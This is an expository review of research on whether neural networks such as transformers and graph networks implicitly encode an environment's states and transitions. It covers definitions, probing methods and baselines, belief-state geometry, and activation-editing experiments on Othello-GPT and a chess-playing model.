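# Implicit world models in attention and message-passing networks: do learned weights encode how an environment changes?

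## What it means for a network to contain an environment's transitions

An implicit world model is a representation of an environment's states and transitions that forms in a neural network not explicitly built or trained to simulate that environment. The environment can be a board game, a street map, a maze, a collection of moving objects, or anything else with states and a rule for which state can follow which. A network that learns to continue lists of moves or to collect rewards may encode this rule. Or it may score well by relying on patterns in its training data that have little to do with the rule, and then fail when the data change.

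Researchers dispute which of these happens, and how often. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) describes an open debate about transformers, the architecture behind large language models, with some studies reporting emergent world understanding and others incoherent world structure. The dispute is partly about vocabulary. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) recalls heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and proposes criteria that an experiment can check. These criteria cover only states. Containing an environment's transitions is a stronger property, and defining it requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

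### States, actions and values

The state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. In a deterministic environment, one next state has probability 1.

A very small environment is enough to show most of what follows. It has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, the action left leads to B and right leads to C. In B the only action is right and in C the only action is left, and both lead to D, where everything ends. An adjacency matrix records these steps, with a 1 wherever one step leads from the row's state to the column's state:

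| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself counts two-step routes, and the only nonzero entry in the product is a 2 in row A, column D. The matrix doesn't record which action produces each transition, so swapping left and right at A would leave it unchanged. The full transition function requires one matrix per action. The matrix for left contains A to B and C to D, and the matrix for right contains A to C and B to D.

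A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. The value $V(s)$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward under its policy, and the Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from there. When the reward depends on the state reached, as in Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, the two quantities obey

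$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s')+\gamma V(s')\,\bigr].$$

Suppose reaching D gives a reward of 1, nothing else gives any reward, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then B and C each have value 1, and both actions at A have a Q-value of 0.9. These numbers are all computed from the transition function, but none of them would change if left led to C and right to B. This is an example of value equivalence, which Letcher and colleagues discuss.

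### Attention and message passing

A transformer represents each token of its input (a word, or a move in a game) as a list of numbers, a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. The intermediate values that it computes for one input are its activations. The numbers that training fixes, and that stay the same from one input to the next, are its parameters. Write $h_i$ for the vector at position $i$. One attention head, in the slightly simplified form that Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, gives, computes

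$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(W_Q h_i\cdot W_K h_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(W_Q h_i\cdot W_K h_k)},\qquad \mathrm{head}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,W_V h_j .$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are parameters, but the attention weights $w_{ij}$ are not, because the network computes them anew for each input. For each position $i$, the attention weights sum to 1 and determine how much $i$ draws on each position $j$.

A graph neural network works on nodes that edges connect. In one layer of message passing, every node $i$ combines messages from its set of neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$ and then updates its own vector:

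$$m_i=\bigoplus_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\psi(h_i,h_j),\qquad h_i'=\phi(h_i,m_i).$$

Here $\psi$ and $\phi$ are small learned networks that all nodes share, and $\bigoplus$ is an operation, such as a sum or a maximum, whose result doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours.

Attention is a special case of message passing. In a transformer layer, every position is a neighbour of every other and of itself. The message from $j$ to $i$ is $w_{ij}W_V h_j$, the messages are summed, and $\phi$ is the rest of the layer (adding the old vector back, rescaling, and applying a feedforward network at each position). A transformer is therefore a message-passing network on a fully connected graph whose edge weights it computes itself. The denominator of $w_{ij}$ runs over all positions, so a message depends on more than the two vectors at its ends, and Joshi therefore gives the message function the whole set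 of vectors. Setting $w_{ij}$ to zero wherever two nodes have no edge between them turns the transformer into a graph attention network. Transformers that predict sequences fall between the two, because a causal mask removes every edge from a later position to an earlier one.

If each node in the four-state graph network collects messages from the states it leads to, information about D reaches B and C after one layer and can reach A only after two. In an unmasked transformer with the four states as tokens, information about D can reach A in one layer, although no single transition connects them. The graph network's wiring already contains the transitions. If a transformer's computation follows them, they must have come from something other than its wiring.

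### Three places where transitions can reside

A network can store an environment's transitions in its parameters. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, train networks to memorise the edges of one fixed graph and describe the simplest way a network could store them. Each state $u$ has a vector $\Phi(u)$ of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other states, and the parameter matrix $W$ is the sum of $\Phi(u)\Phi(v)^{\top}$ over every edge from $u$ to $v$. The product $\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v)$ is then 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it does not. For the four-state example, $W$ has four terms and is the adjacency matrix above, up to a rotation of the coordinates. Because the edges are stored in $W$, they stay the same whatever the next input is.

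A network can also infer transitions from the current input and represent them in its attention weights. It computes a new attention matrix for each head and layer every time it runs, using a procedure stored in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for deciding which positions are relevant to which others. An attention matrix has a row and a column for every token, like an adjacency matrix, but this resemblance is weak evidence that the two encode the same connections. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, found that when transformers on graph data could attend to all nodes, the resulting attention pattern tended not to correlate with the input graph.

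The third possibility is that the transitions are in the input. A prompt may list the edges of a graph, or a graph network may use an adjacency matrix to determine which nodes exchange messages. If a network receives the four-state graph in this way and outputs D as the state after B, the answer doesn't show whether its parameters encode this environment. They may encode something more general, such as a rule for using whatever graph it is given.

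Whether transitions are stored in the weights or given in the prompt affects what a network can learn to do. Noroozizadeh and colleagues study path-star graphs, in which several paths of equal length run outward from one root. The task is to produce the path from the root to a given end point. Earlier transformers that received a new graph in each prompt failed even on small graphs. Transformers that had memorised a single graph in their weights succeeded even when it was very large, including on end points whose full path had never appeared in training.

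### Three kinds of training

A transition function inside a network is unsurprising if the network was trained to predict states. *WoW* (2025), a work on world models learned through embodied interaction, describes the usual method, which is to collect triples of an observation, an action and the following observation, and train the network to minimise its prediction error, typically the mean squared error, on the following observation. *Graph World Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent for environments represented as graphs, where a transition module computes the next graph from the current one, the action and a memory of the past. The designers of such systems know which component holds the transitions because they built it for that purpose. These are explicit world models, included here as a contrast to implicit ones.

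In sequence prediction, the network learns to predict the next symbol of a sequence, so what it learns depends on what the symbols are. If they are states, the walks through the four-state environment are A B D and A C D. After A, the best prediction gives B and C probabilities that match how often each follows A in the data. After B, it gives D a probability of 1. These probabilities are the rows of the adjacency matrix, rescaled to sum to 1. Training on next nodes therefore comes close to state prediction. The only difference is that the actions are missing, so the network cannot learn which action leads from A to B.

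If the symbols are moves instead, the same two walks read "left right" and "right left". After "left" the correct prediction is "right", and no symbol for B appears in the input or as a target. A network can predict perfectly from a list of the two sequences, which doesn't show that both end in the same state. Board game transcripts also record only moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on transcripts of the game Othello. Each token names the tile where a player put a disc, and the transcripts never show the board or the discs that each move flips. A network that represents the board must compute it from the moves, and doing so lowers the loss only to the extent that it improves the predicted move.

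Task-only training includes no loss for predicting future states or observations. For example, an agent may learn Q-values from rewards, or a graph network may learn to classify scientific papers by topic from labels and a citation graph. If such a network contains transitions, it learned them because they helped with the task or as a by-product of training.

On one formal reading, every language model already has a transition function. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats the text so far as the state and the choice of the next token as the action, so the transition appends that token to the text. The paper notes that this transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy. This definition of state would also count "left right" and "right left" as different states, even if both leave the environment in the same state. A claim worth testing therefore has to be about the states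 of the environment rather than the history of symbols.

### A definition for states

Li and colleagues split the network in two at some layer. The first part, $f_1$, turns the input into activations, and the second part, $f_2$, turns the activations into the output. Their definition uses several more symbols, which the table illustrates with a network that predicts moves in the four-state environment.

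| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | the world | the environment and its history |
| $\alpha: W\to X$ | observation, which produces the input | writing down the moves so far |
| $Z$ | activations at the chosen layer | the vectors after, say, layer 2 |
| $Y$ | output | scores for the next move |
| $M$ | simplified image of the world | the label A, B, C or D |
| $\varphi_1: W\to M$ | modelling function | naming the current state |
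| $g: Z\to M$ | read-out from the activations | a linear map to the four labels |

The activations contain the world model $M$ if $\varphi_1 = g\circ f_1\circ\alpha$. Observing the world, running the first part of the network and reading the result with $g$ must give the same label as inspecting the world directly. Both $g$ and $\varphi_1$ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise the definition would be empty, since one could pick any $g$ and declare whatever it produced to be the model. A complicated $g$ might also compute the label itself, in which case we would learn little about the network from its success. Experimenters call $g$ a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from activations, and it is very often linear.

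Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. One is that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input. The four-state environment is too small to meet this condition. Let $L_1$ be 1 if the first move was left and 0 otherwise, and define $R_1$, $L_2$ and $R_2$ in the same way. Then $L_1-R_2$ is 1 exactly in state B, $R_1-L_2$ exactly in C, $L_2+R_2$ exactly in D, and $1-L_1-R_1$ exactly in A. A linear probe that finds the state in the activations therefore doesn't show that the network learned it, because the state is already a linear function of the moves. Othello is a better test because the colour of a tile's disc is generally not a linear function of the moves, although whether the tile is occupied is.

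Real data can already contain the state that a probe looks for. Li and colleagues point to a theorem by Floris Takens showing that $2n+1$ successive scalar measurements are typically enough to reconstruct the state of an $n$-dimensional system. Finding that state in the activations of a network that received those measurements therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything. For doubtful cases, they suggest replacing $f_1$ with a random function as a control and checking whether a probe does just as well.

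The model counts as *emergent* if no simple function can recover it from the output either. For example, a representation of sentiment is not emergent in a network whose task is to judge the sentiment of a text, because the output already gives the sentiment. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.

The model is *causal* only if the rest of the network uses it. Activations might encode the state perfectly in half of their coordinates while $f_2$ computes the output from the other half. A model is causally complete if $M$ alone determines the output. This is a demanding condition for a large network, so a weaker version requires only that $M$ determine some aspect of the output that varies. The standard example is a single neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to continue product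 reviews. Its activation tracked the review's sentiment, and fixing it at 0 or 1 made the continuations negative or positive, though it generally did not determine the next character.

None of these equations holds exactly in practice. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation as evidence for a world model that partly explains the network's behaviour, possibly alongside rules of thumb.

### Why encoding states is weaker than encoding transitions

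Under these conditions, if a network predicts the next node of a graph, its representation of the current state is not learned in the required sense, because that state is its input, and its representation of the next state is not emergent, because that state is its output. Neither representation would qualify even if the network's parameters held the complete transition table of a large graph, because training has added only the step between the two states.

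A network can also represent states accurately without containing a transition function. Its early layers could amount to a table that pairs every move sequence with the state it leads to. A probe would read A, B, C and D without error, and later layers could make full use of them. But no part of the network would take a state and an action and return a state, and the network could not look up a sequence missing from the table. Li and colleagues use a lookup table for tic-tac-toe to argue that accurate behaviour does not establish a world model, and the same table illustrates the point about transition functions. They acknowledge this limit and name a joint account of states, actions and results as an important extension. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires that the internal state change over time in a way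 that predicts what follows and that it reflect the consequences of actions.

An extra check closes the gap. Write $e(s)$ for the network's encoding of state $s$, and $U$ for an update that acts on encodings. In a deterministic environment, with $T(s,a)$ now standing for the next state itself, the requirement is

$$U\bigl(e(s),a\bigr)=e\bigl(T(s,a)\bigr)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every action } a \text{ available in it.}$$

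Encoding a state and then updating its code for an action must give the same result as taking the action in the environment and encoding the resulting state. In the example, updating A's code with left must give B's code, and updating B's code with right must give the same result as updating C's code with left. *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) calls an encoding action-equivariant if it has this property and also meets a matching condition on rewards.

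An encoding can satisfy the equation trivially by sending all four states to one point that the update leaves unchanged. Van der Pol and colleagues found this collapse to be a trivial solution of their training loss, especially when rewards are sparse, and prevented it by adding a term that pushes the predicted next encoding away from the encodings of other states. Merging only some of the states can be legitimate. Their framework allows actions to be renamed depending on the state, so every move in the example can be called "forward" and B and C can be treated as a single middle state. The resulting three-state chain passes the check, including for rewards, and is a correct simplification of the environment, but it does not specify whether the next legal move is left or right.

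A more serious difficulty is that $U$ might not come from the network. As long as the four codes differ, a researcher can always write down a table of updates that makes the equation true, and the table would contain the transitions whether or not the network did. For an implicit world model, the network itself must therefore compute $U$. Van der Pol and colleagues did not have this problem because they trained their update function explicitly on observed transitions.

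Transformers are a particular reason to doubt this, because attention lets every position look up all earlier tokens. Teoh and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token training therefore puts no pressure on a transformer to compress the past into a compact state with consistent updates. They add a second objective, which trains a small auxiliary network to predict the transformer's next hidden state (its final-layer activations at the next position) from only the current hidden state and the next token. They prove that if this prediction succeeds and the next-token predictions are also correct, the hidden state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. They call the added condition transition consistency. The term is also used more broadly to mean that a model treats action sequences as if they follow a single set of states and transitions, so that "left right" and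 "right left" have the same continuations when they lead to the same state.

Without such an objective, a transformer can compute the right code for D after "left right" by working through both moves from the beginning, without using the code for B that it computed one position earlier. Reading the two codes off the activations cannot rule this out, so an experimenter would have to show that the code for D depends on the code for B.

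## Probes: which states can be read from activations

To test whether the code for one state depends on the code for another, an experimenter first has to find the codes, usually with a probe. They run the trained network on many inputs with its parameters fixed and save the activations $x$ from one layer. If they can simulate the environment, they can label each saved vector with the true state, such as A, B, C or D in the four-state example. They then fit the probe to predict these labels from some of the vectors and score it on the others.

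A linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $W$ contains all the probe's learned weights and softmax converts $Wx$ into one probability per label. The common non-linear version adds a hidden layer, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If the target is a quantity, such as the position of a ball, the probe is a regression and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means they are worse than the average.

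### What a score has to beat

A complicated probe may compute the label itself instead of reading it from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this risk with control tasks, which have random labels that only the probe can have learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. When Hewitt and Liang probed language models for parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

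A simple probe's success isn't conclusive, so experimenters also fit the same probe to an untrained network, whose parameters are still random. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows that a linear probe can also read the state accurately from a rich random network, and proposes also running the regression in reverse, from the state to the activations. Both regressions work if the activations are mostly a linear function of the state. A random network may map the state onto a curved surface, in which case only the regression from activations to state works.

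The input itself sets another baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

A probe with $U$ near 1 recovers nearly everything that the simple description leaves out. If $U$ is zero or negative, the score is no evidence that the network computed anything beyond that description.

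### Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on an 8 by 8 board, with four discs in the centre at the start. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can recolour discs several squares away.

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 80% of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers and represents each position in the sequence by 512 numbers. On games outside the training data, the championship version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-game version's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, they retrained it on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate was 0.02%. Some of the test boards could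 have come up in training through other openings, but none of the test sequences had.

They then fitted probes that classify each tile as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of about 47%. Linear probes on the random-game version never got below 20.4%, not far from the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did much better, reaching 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network at that layer. Their lowest error rate on the championship version was 9.4%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

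The obstacle for linear probes was labelling discs by colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each tile as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc of that player and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $c$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc's colour is the product $c\,m$. If the activations contain $m$ along some direction, that direction gives the right colour on black's turns and the wrong one on white's, and no fixed linear map can correct this. A hidden layer can compute the product, so part of the computation probably happened in the non-linear probes themselves. With the new labels, a linear probe's accuracy rose from 90.9% in the first layer to 99.6% in the seventh.

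| Probe | Labels | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 72.4%, untrained network |
| One hidden layer, Li and colleagues | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 73.8%, untrained network |
| Linear, Nanda and colleagues | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 61.8%, most common content of each tile at each move |
| Linear, Garg | black, white, empty | 74% | 80%, floor from disc placement |
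| Linear, Garg | mine, yours, empty | 99% | 81%, floor from disc placement |

Nanda and colleagues also report an untrained baseline of 34% to 37%, but this is a weak comparison because always answering "empty" would score higher. Garg's floor is harder to beat. It uses only a record of which player placed each disc, ignoring every flip, and correctly labels 80% of tiles as black, white or empty. The linear black/white probe scores below 80%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the linear probe recovers 92% of what the floor misses. Garg notes that approximating flips with rules of thumb would raise the floor and reduce this share.

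Some doubt remains about any probe that learns from labels of the true board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) avoids such probes by training seven language models on Othello moves and comparing them with each other. It aligns the models, with and without supervision, by searching for a map that carries one model's vectors onto another's, then uses cosine similarity to measure how closely the matched vectors point in the same direction. The board features the models had learned were highly similar. This is evidence that different architectures learn similar representations of the game. It is weaker evidence that they represent the board, because the comparison does not involve the true board. Models trained on the same games could also resemble each other because they learned the same statistics about which moves tend to occur together.

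### Belief states

A list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, but in many environments the observations leave the state uncertain. The best a predictor can do then is keep a probability for each possible state, a distribution called a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between states that an observer cannot see and emit a symbol with each move.

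Their simplest example has three states and endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. From $S_0$ it emits 0 and moves to $S_1$, from $S_1$ it emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, and from $S_R$ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to $S_0$. One matrix per symbol records the probability of emitting that symbol while moving from the row's state to the column's state, in the order $S_0, S_1, S_R$:

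$$T^{(0)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\\tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\\tfrac12&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the belief is the row vector $\eta$ and the next symbol is $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities sum to 1. An observer who has seen nothing starts with $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. After a 0, the product with $T^{(0)}$ is $(\tfrac16,\tfrac13,0)$, which rescales to $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23,0)$. If a 1 follows, the belief becomes $(0,0,1)$, and the observer is certain that the process is in $S_R$.

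The sequence "10" leads instead to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. After both "01" and "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network trained only to predict that symbol does not immediately need to distinguish the two beliefs. But the symbol after next is certain to be 0 after "01", and has only a one in four chance of being 0 after "10".

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used Mess3, a process that also has three hidden states but whose possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They trained a transformer on its output and fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at the final layer to the correct belief for each input. The fractal appeared in the regression's output, emerging gradually as the transformer trained. It remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs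 among the inputs, all points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression could not have produced the shape on its own.

In Mess3, though, beliefs that lie far apart also give clearly different predictions for the next symbol, so a network could show this geometry just by representing its own output. Shai and colleagues addressed this with another process, in which many of the 36 beliefs share a next-symbol prediction. The final layer didn't contain the full geometry, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the represented beliefs matched the true distances with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. This result is stronger than the one for Mess3 because the network kept distinctions that its immediate output didn't need.

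Probing for belief states tests whether a model has learned transitions more directly than probing for Othello boards does, because the correct belief depends on the probabilities in $T^{(x)}$. How much of a probe's score comes from this dependence varies with the data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text that another model had generated while a hidden variable moved around a ring of eight states. A linear regression could recover the beliefs from the trained model's activations. For a control model whose training data contained the eight states equally often, the paper reports an $R^2$ only about 0.08 lower, and it attributes the difference to the first model having learned how one state constrains the next. Given enough text from a single state, a model can identify that state without having learned anything about the ring.

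A predictor that uses only the last $k$ symbols can also appear to track a belief state, so *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) compares language models with such predictors. Even if a probe reads the belief state perfectly, the network could be updating each belief from the previous one or computing it from the whole sequence, because multiplying all the matrices in order and rescaling once gives the same result. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses this question by relating attention to the belief update.

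### Networks trained to predict states

IRIS and DIAMOND are explicit world models trained to predict future frames of Atari games. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and passes them to a transformer that predicts future tokens. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed both models on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, taking the true positions and scores from each game's memory.

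In Breakout, linear probes on IRIS and DIAMOND predicted the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.999. But the same regression on raw pixels did about as well, so these results don't show what the models learned. The ball's horizontal position is more informative, because raw pixels gave an $R^2$ of −1.31, against 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND. For its vertical position, the $R^2$ was lower, at 0.58 for IRIS and 0.57 for DIAMOND. In Pong, which is visually simpler, the reported $R^2$ for the ball was 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

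A probe of the part of IRIS that compresses single frames already predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.83, and the transformer's ten layers raised this by only 0.02. Almost none of the probe's success can therefore come from the transformer, which is the component that learned the dynamics. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly models change over time, which probes of single frames cannot fully evaluate. Zhang also did not probe for the ball's direction or speed, which affect where it goes next, so even perfect scores would have covered only part of the state.

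A linear probe recovers almost every tile of the board from Othello-GPT's activations, although the network's input never shows the board. IRIS, by contrast, receives images in which the ball is visible. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of whether a network was trained on states. IRIS certainly contains a transition model, but probing for positions barely detects it.

### Probing for change

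To test for something closer to the transition itself, Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations to find the tiles that the latest move had flipped. The probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms, reached 97% in the sixth layer. The flipped tiles and the new disc together make up the difference between the previous board and the current one. But the network could compute this difference from the list of moves without updating a stored board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to work through a full game one board at a time, and Othello-GPT has eight.

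Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. That layer receives only the moves and their positions, so its representation of one board cannot depend on its representation of the previous board. The network therefore didn't produce the state the probe reads by applying a transition function to an earlier state.

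Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, probed Othello-GPT for the rules of the game. Linear probes on its activations separated legal from illegal moves, and also distinguished moves onto occupied tiles, moves that enclosed nothing, and moves made out of turn. They then tested a detector that needs no legality labels. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and its score rises when the shifts become unusually small. In a random pair of one illegal and one legal move, the illegal move scored higher about 68% of the time (chance is 50%). Cao and colleagues do not claim that the network uses this signal. Legality is also only part of a transition function, which must also specify how each move changes the board.

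The most direct approach is to train a probe to predict the next state from the activations and an action. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) does this with agents trained on rewards, in an environment where the outcome at a fork depends on which of several hidden versions of the environment the agent is in. For one agent with memory, always predicting the most frequent next state at the fork was wrong 46% of the time, while a probe with access to the memory was wrong 17% of the time. For an agent without memory, the probe did no better than the baseline. The memory therefore carried information about which version the agent was in. But the probe had two layers and was trained on examples of the same transitions it had to predict, so it could have learned what each action does in each version and used the agent's memory only to identify the version.

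## Interventions: whether the network uses the states it represents

A world model is causal if the network uses the states a probe can read. Experimenters test this by changing activations or disabling part of the network, then checking whether the output changes as expected if the network uses those states.

### Editing, patching and ablation

Activation editing usually starts from a probe. In the four-state environment, a network that has read "left" should represent B and predict "right". The experimenter runs the network up to some layer, changes the activations there until the probe outputs C instead of B, and then runs the remaining layers. If those layers use the represented state, the prediction should switch to "left", the only move from C; otherwise it should remain "right". A successful edit shows that the representation influences the output in the way the state would, but not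 how the network computed the representation. A failed edit is hard to interpret, because the change may have produced activations that the network never normally produces, or left a second copy of the state intact.

Activation patching needs no probe, because the replacement values come from a real run. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe the procedure. The experimenter chooses a clean input $x$ and a corrupted input $x'$ that lead to different outputs, $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$. They run the network on $x$ and save its activations, then run it on $x'$ with one or more activation vectors $h$ replaced by the saved ones. Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the log-probability of $\hat y$ minus that of $\hat y'$. The effect of the patch is

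$$\mathrm{NLD}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}(x';\,h\leftarrow h^{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x)-\mathrm{LD}(x')}.$$

A value near 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value near 1 means it restored the clean output. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the network holds the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Patching alone doesn't show what that information is. If $x$ is "left" and $x'$ is "right", a vector that restores the clean prediction might encode state B, or only that the last move was left.

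Head ablation removes one attention head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs. The experimenter then measures what changes. The average is often safer because later layers may not normally receive zeros. A large effect shows that the network relied on the head, but a small effect is weaker evidence, since other heads may supply the same information.

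A finer version of ablation changes single attention weights. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that in some layers a token attended strongly to every other token except one, and the small weight conveyed information about the exception. Setting such a weight to zero would change little, so the study tested each weight at both zero and a large value.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

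In their 2022 work on Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues edited the represented board one tile at a time. They started from a non-linear probe $p$ and a target board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single tile, and adjusted the activations $x$ at the latest move by gradient descent:

$$x'\leftarrow x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\bigl(p(x),B'\bigr)}{\partial x}.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. This update resembles training a probe, except that the probe stays fixed and the activations change.

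Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use activations that the edit did not change. In one example, Othello-GPT restored the original disc in the next layer. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in each following layer, and the network stopped restoring the disc. Editing five of the eight layers gave the best results.

They tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For each edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

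| Edited board | Errors per case, no edit | Errors per case, after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

These are average counts, not percentages. Every illegal move among the $N$ predictions displaces a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. Without the edit, the network's predictions contained about 1.3 moves that were illegal on the new board. After it, they contained about one such move per 17 cases for reachable boards and one per 33 for unreachable boards. The unreachable boards are stronger evidence because no training game could have contained them. The network applied a general procedure for finding legal moves to whatever board its activations represented.

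Li and colleagues also used edits to find which tiles mattered for a particular move, changing each tile in turn and recording how far the probability of the move fell. In the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, the important tiles were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as expected of a network that imitates strategic play.

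These results satisfy the causal condition for legal moves, but they don't test whether the network represents how a move changes the board. Li and colleagues edited only the activations at the latest move and examined only the next prediction. One could test this by editing the represented board, adding another move, and checking whether the network then represents the board that the move would produce from the edited one.

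### Limits of the same method in chess

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, applied linear edits to a 12-layer transformer they had trained on the moves of 94 million online chess games. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time. For each position, they found the square the network rated most probable and the piece on it, then subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The edit was meant to make the network represent the same board without that piece.

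Without an edit, 0.997 of the network's probability fell on moves that were legal on the real board, but only 0.41 fell on moves that were legal on the target board, mainly because the network's most probable move needed a piece missing from the target board. After the edit, the target-board figure rose to 0.888. A random vector of the same length left the top prediction unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector, so the direction of the edit mattered much more than its size.

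The edited network still put about 11% of its probability on illegal moves, compared with 0.3% in normal play. The test is also less demanding than the one for Othello. An edit that only lowered the probability of one square would score well, because most other moves remain legal. For Othello, Li and colleagues also counted legal moves that the network missed, including any that the edit had just made legal.

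One example in the chess work is more convincing. After white moves a pawn to e4 and black moves a pawn to d5, the network gives 75.8% probability to white capturing on d5. Davis and colleagues edited the network's representation of the board, moving black's pawns from d5 and e7 to d7 and e5, which leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move. The network then gave almost no probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. The edit moved two pieces at once, but this is a single case.

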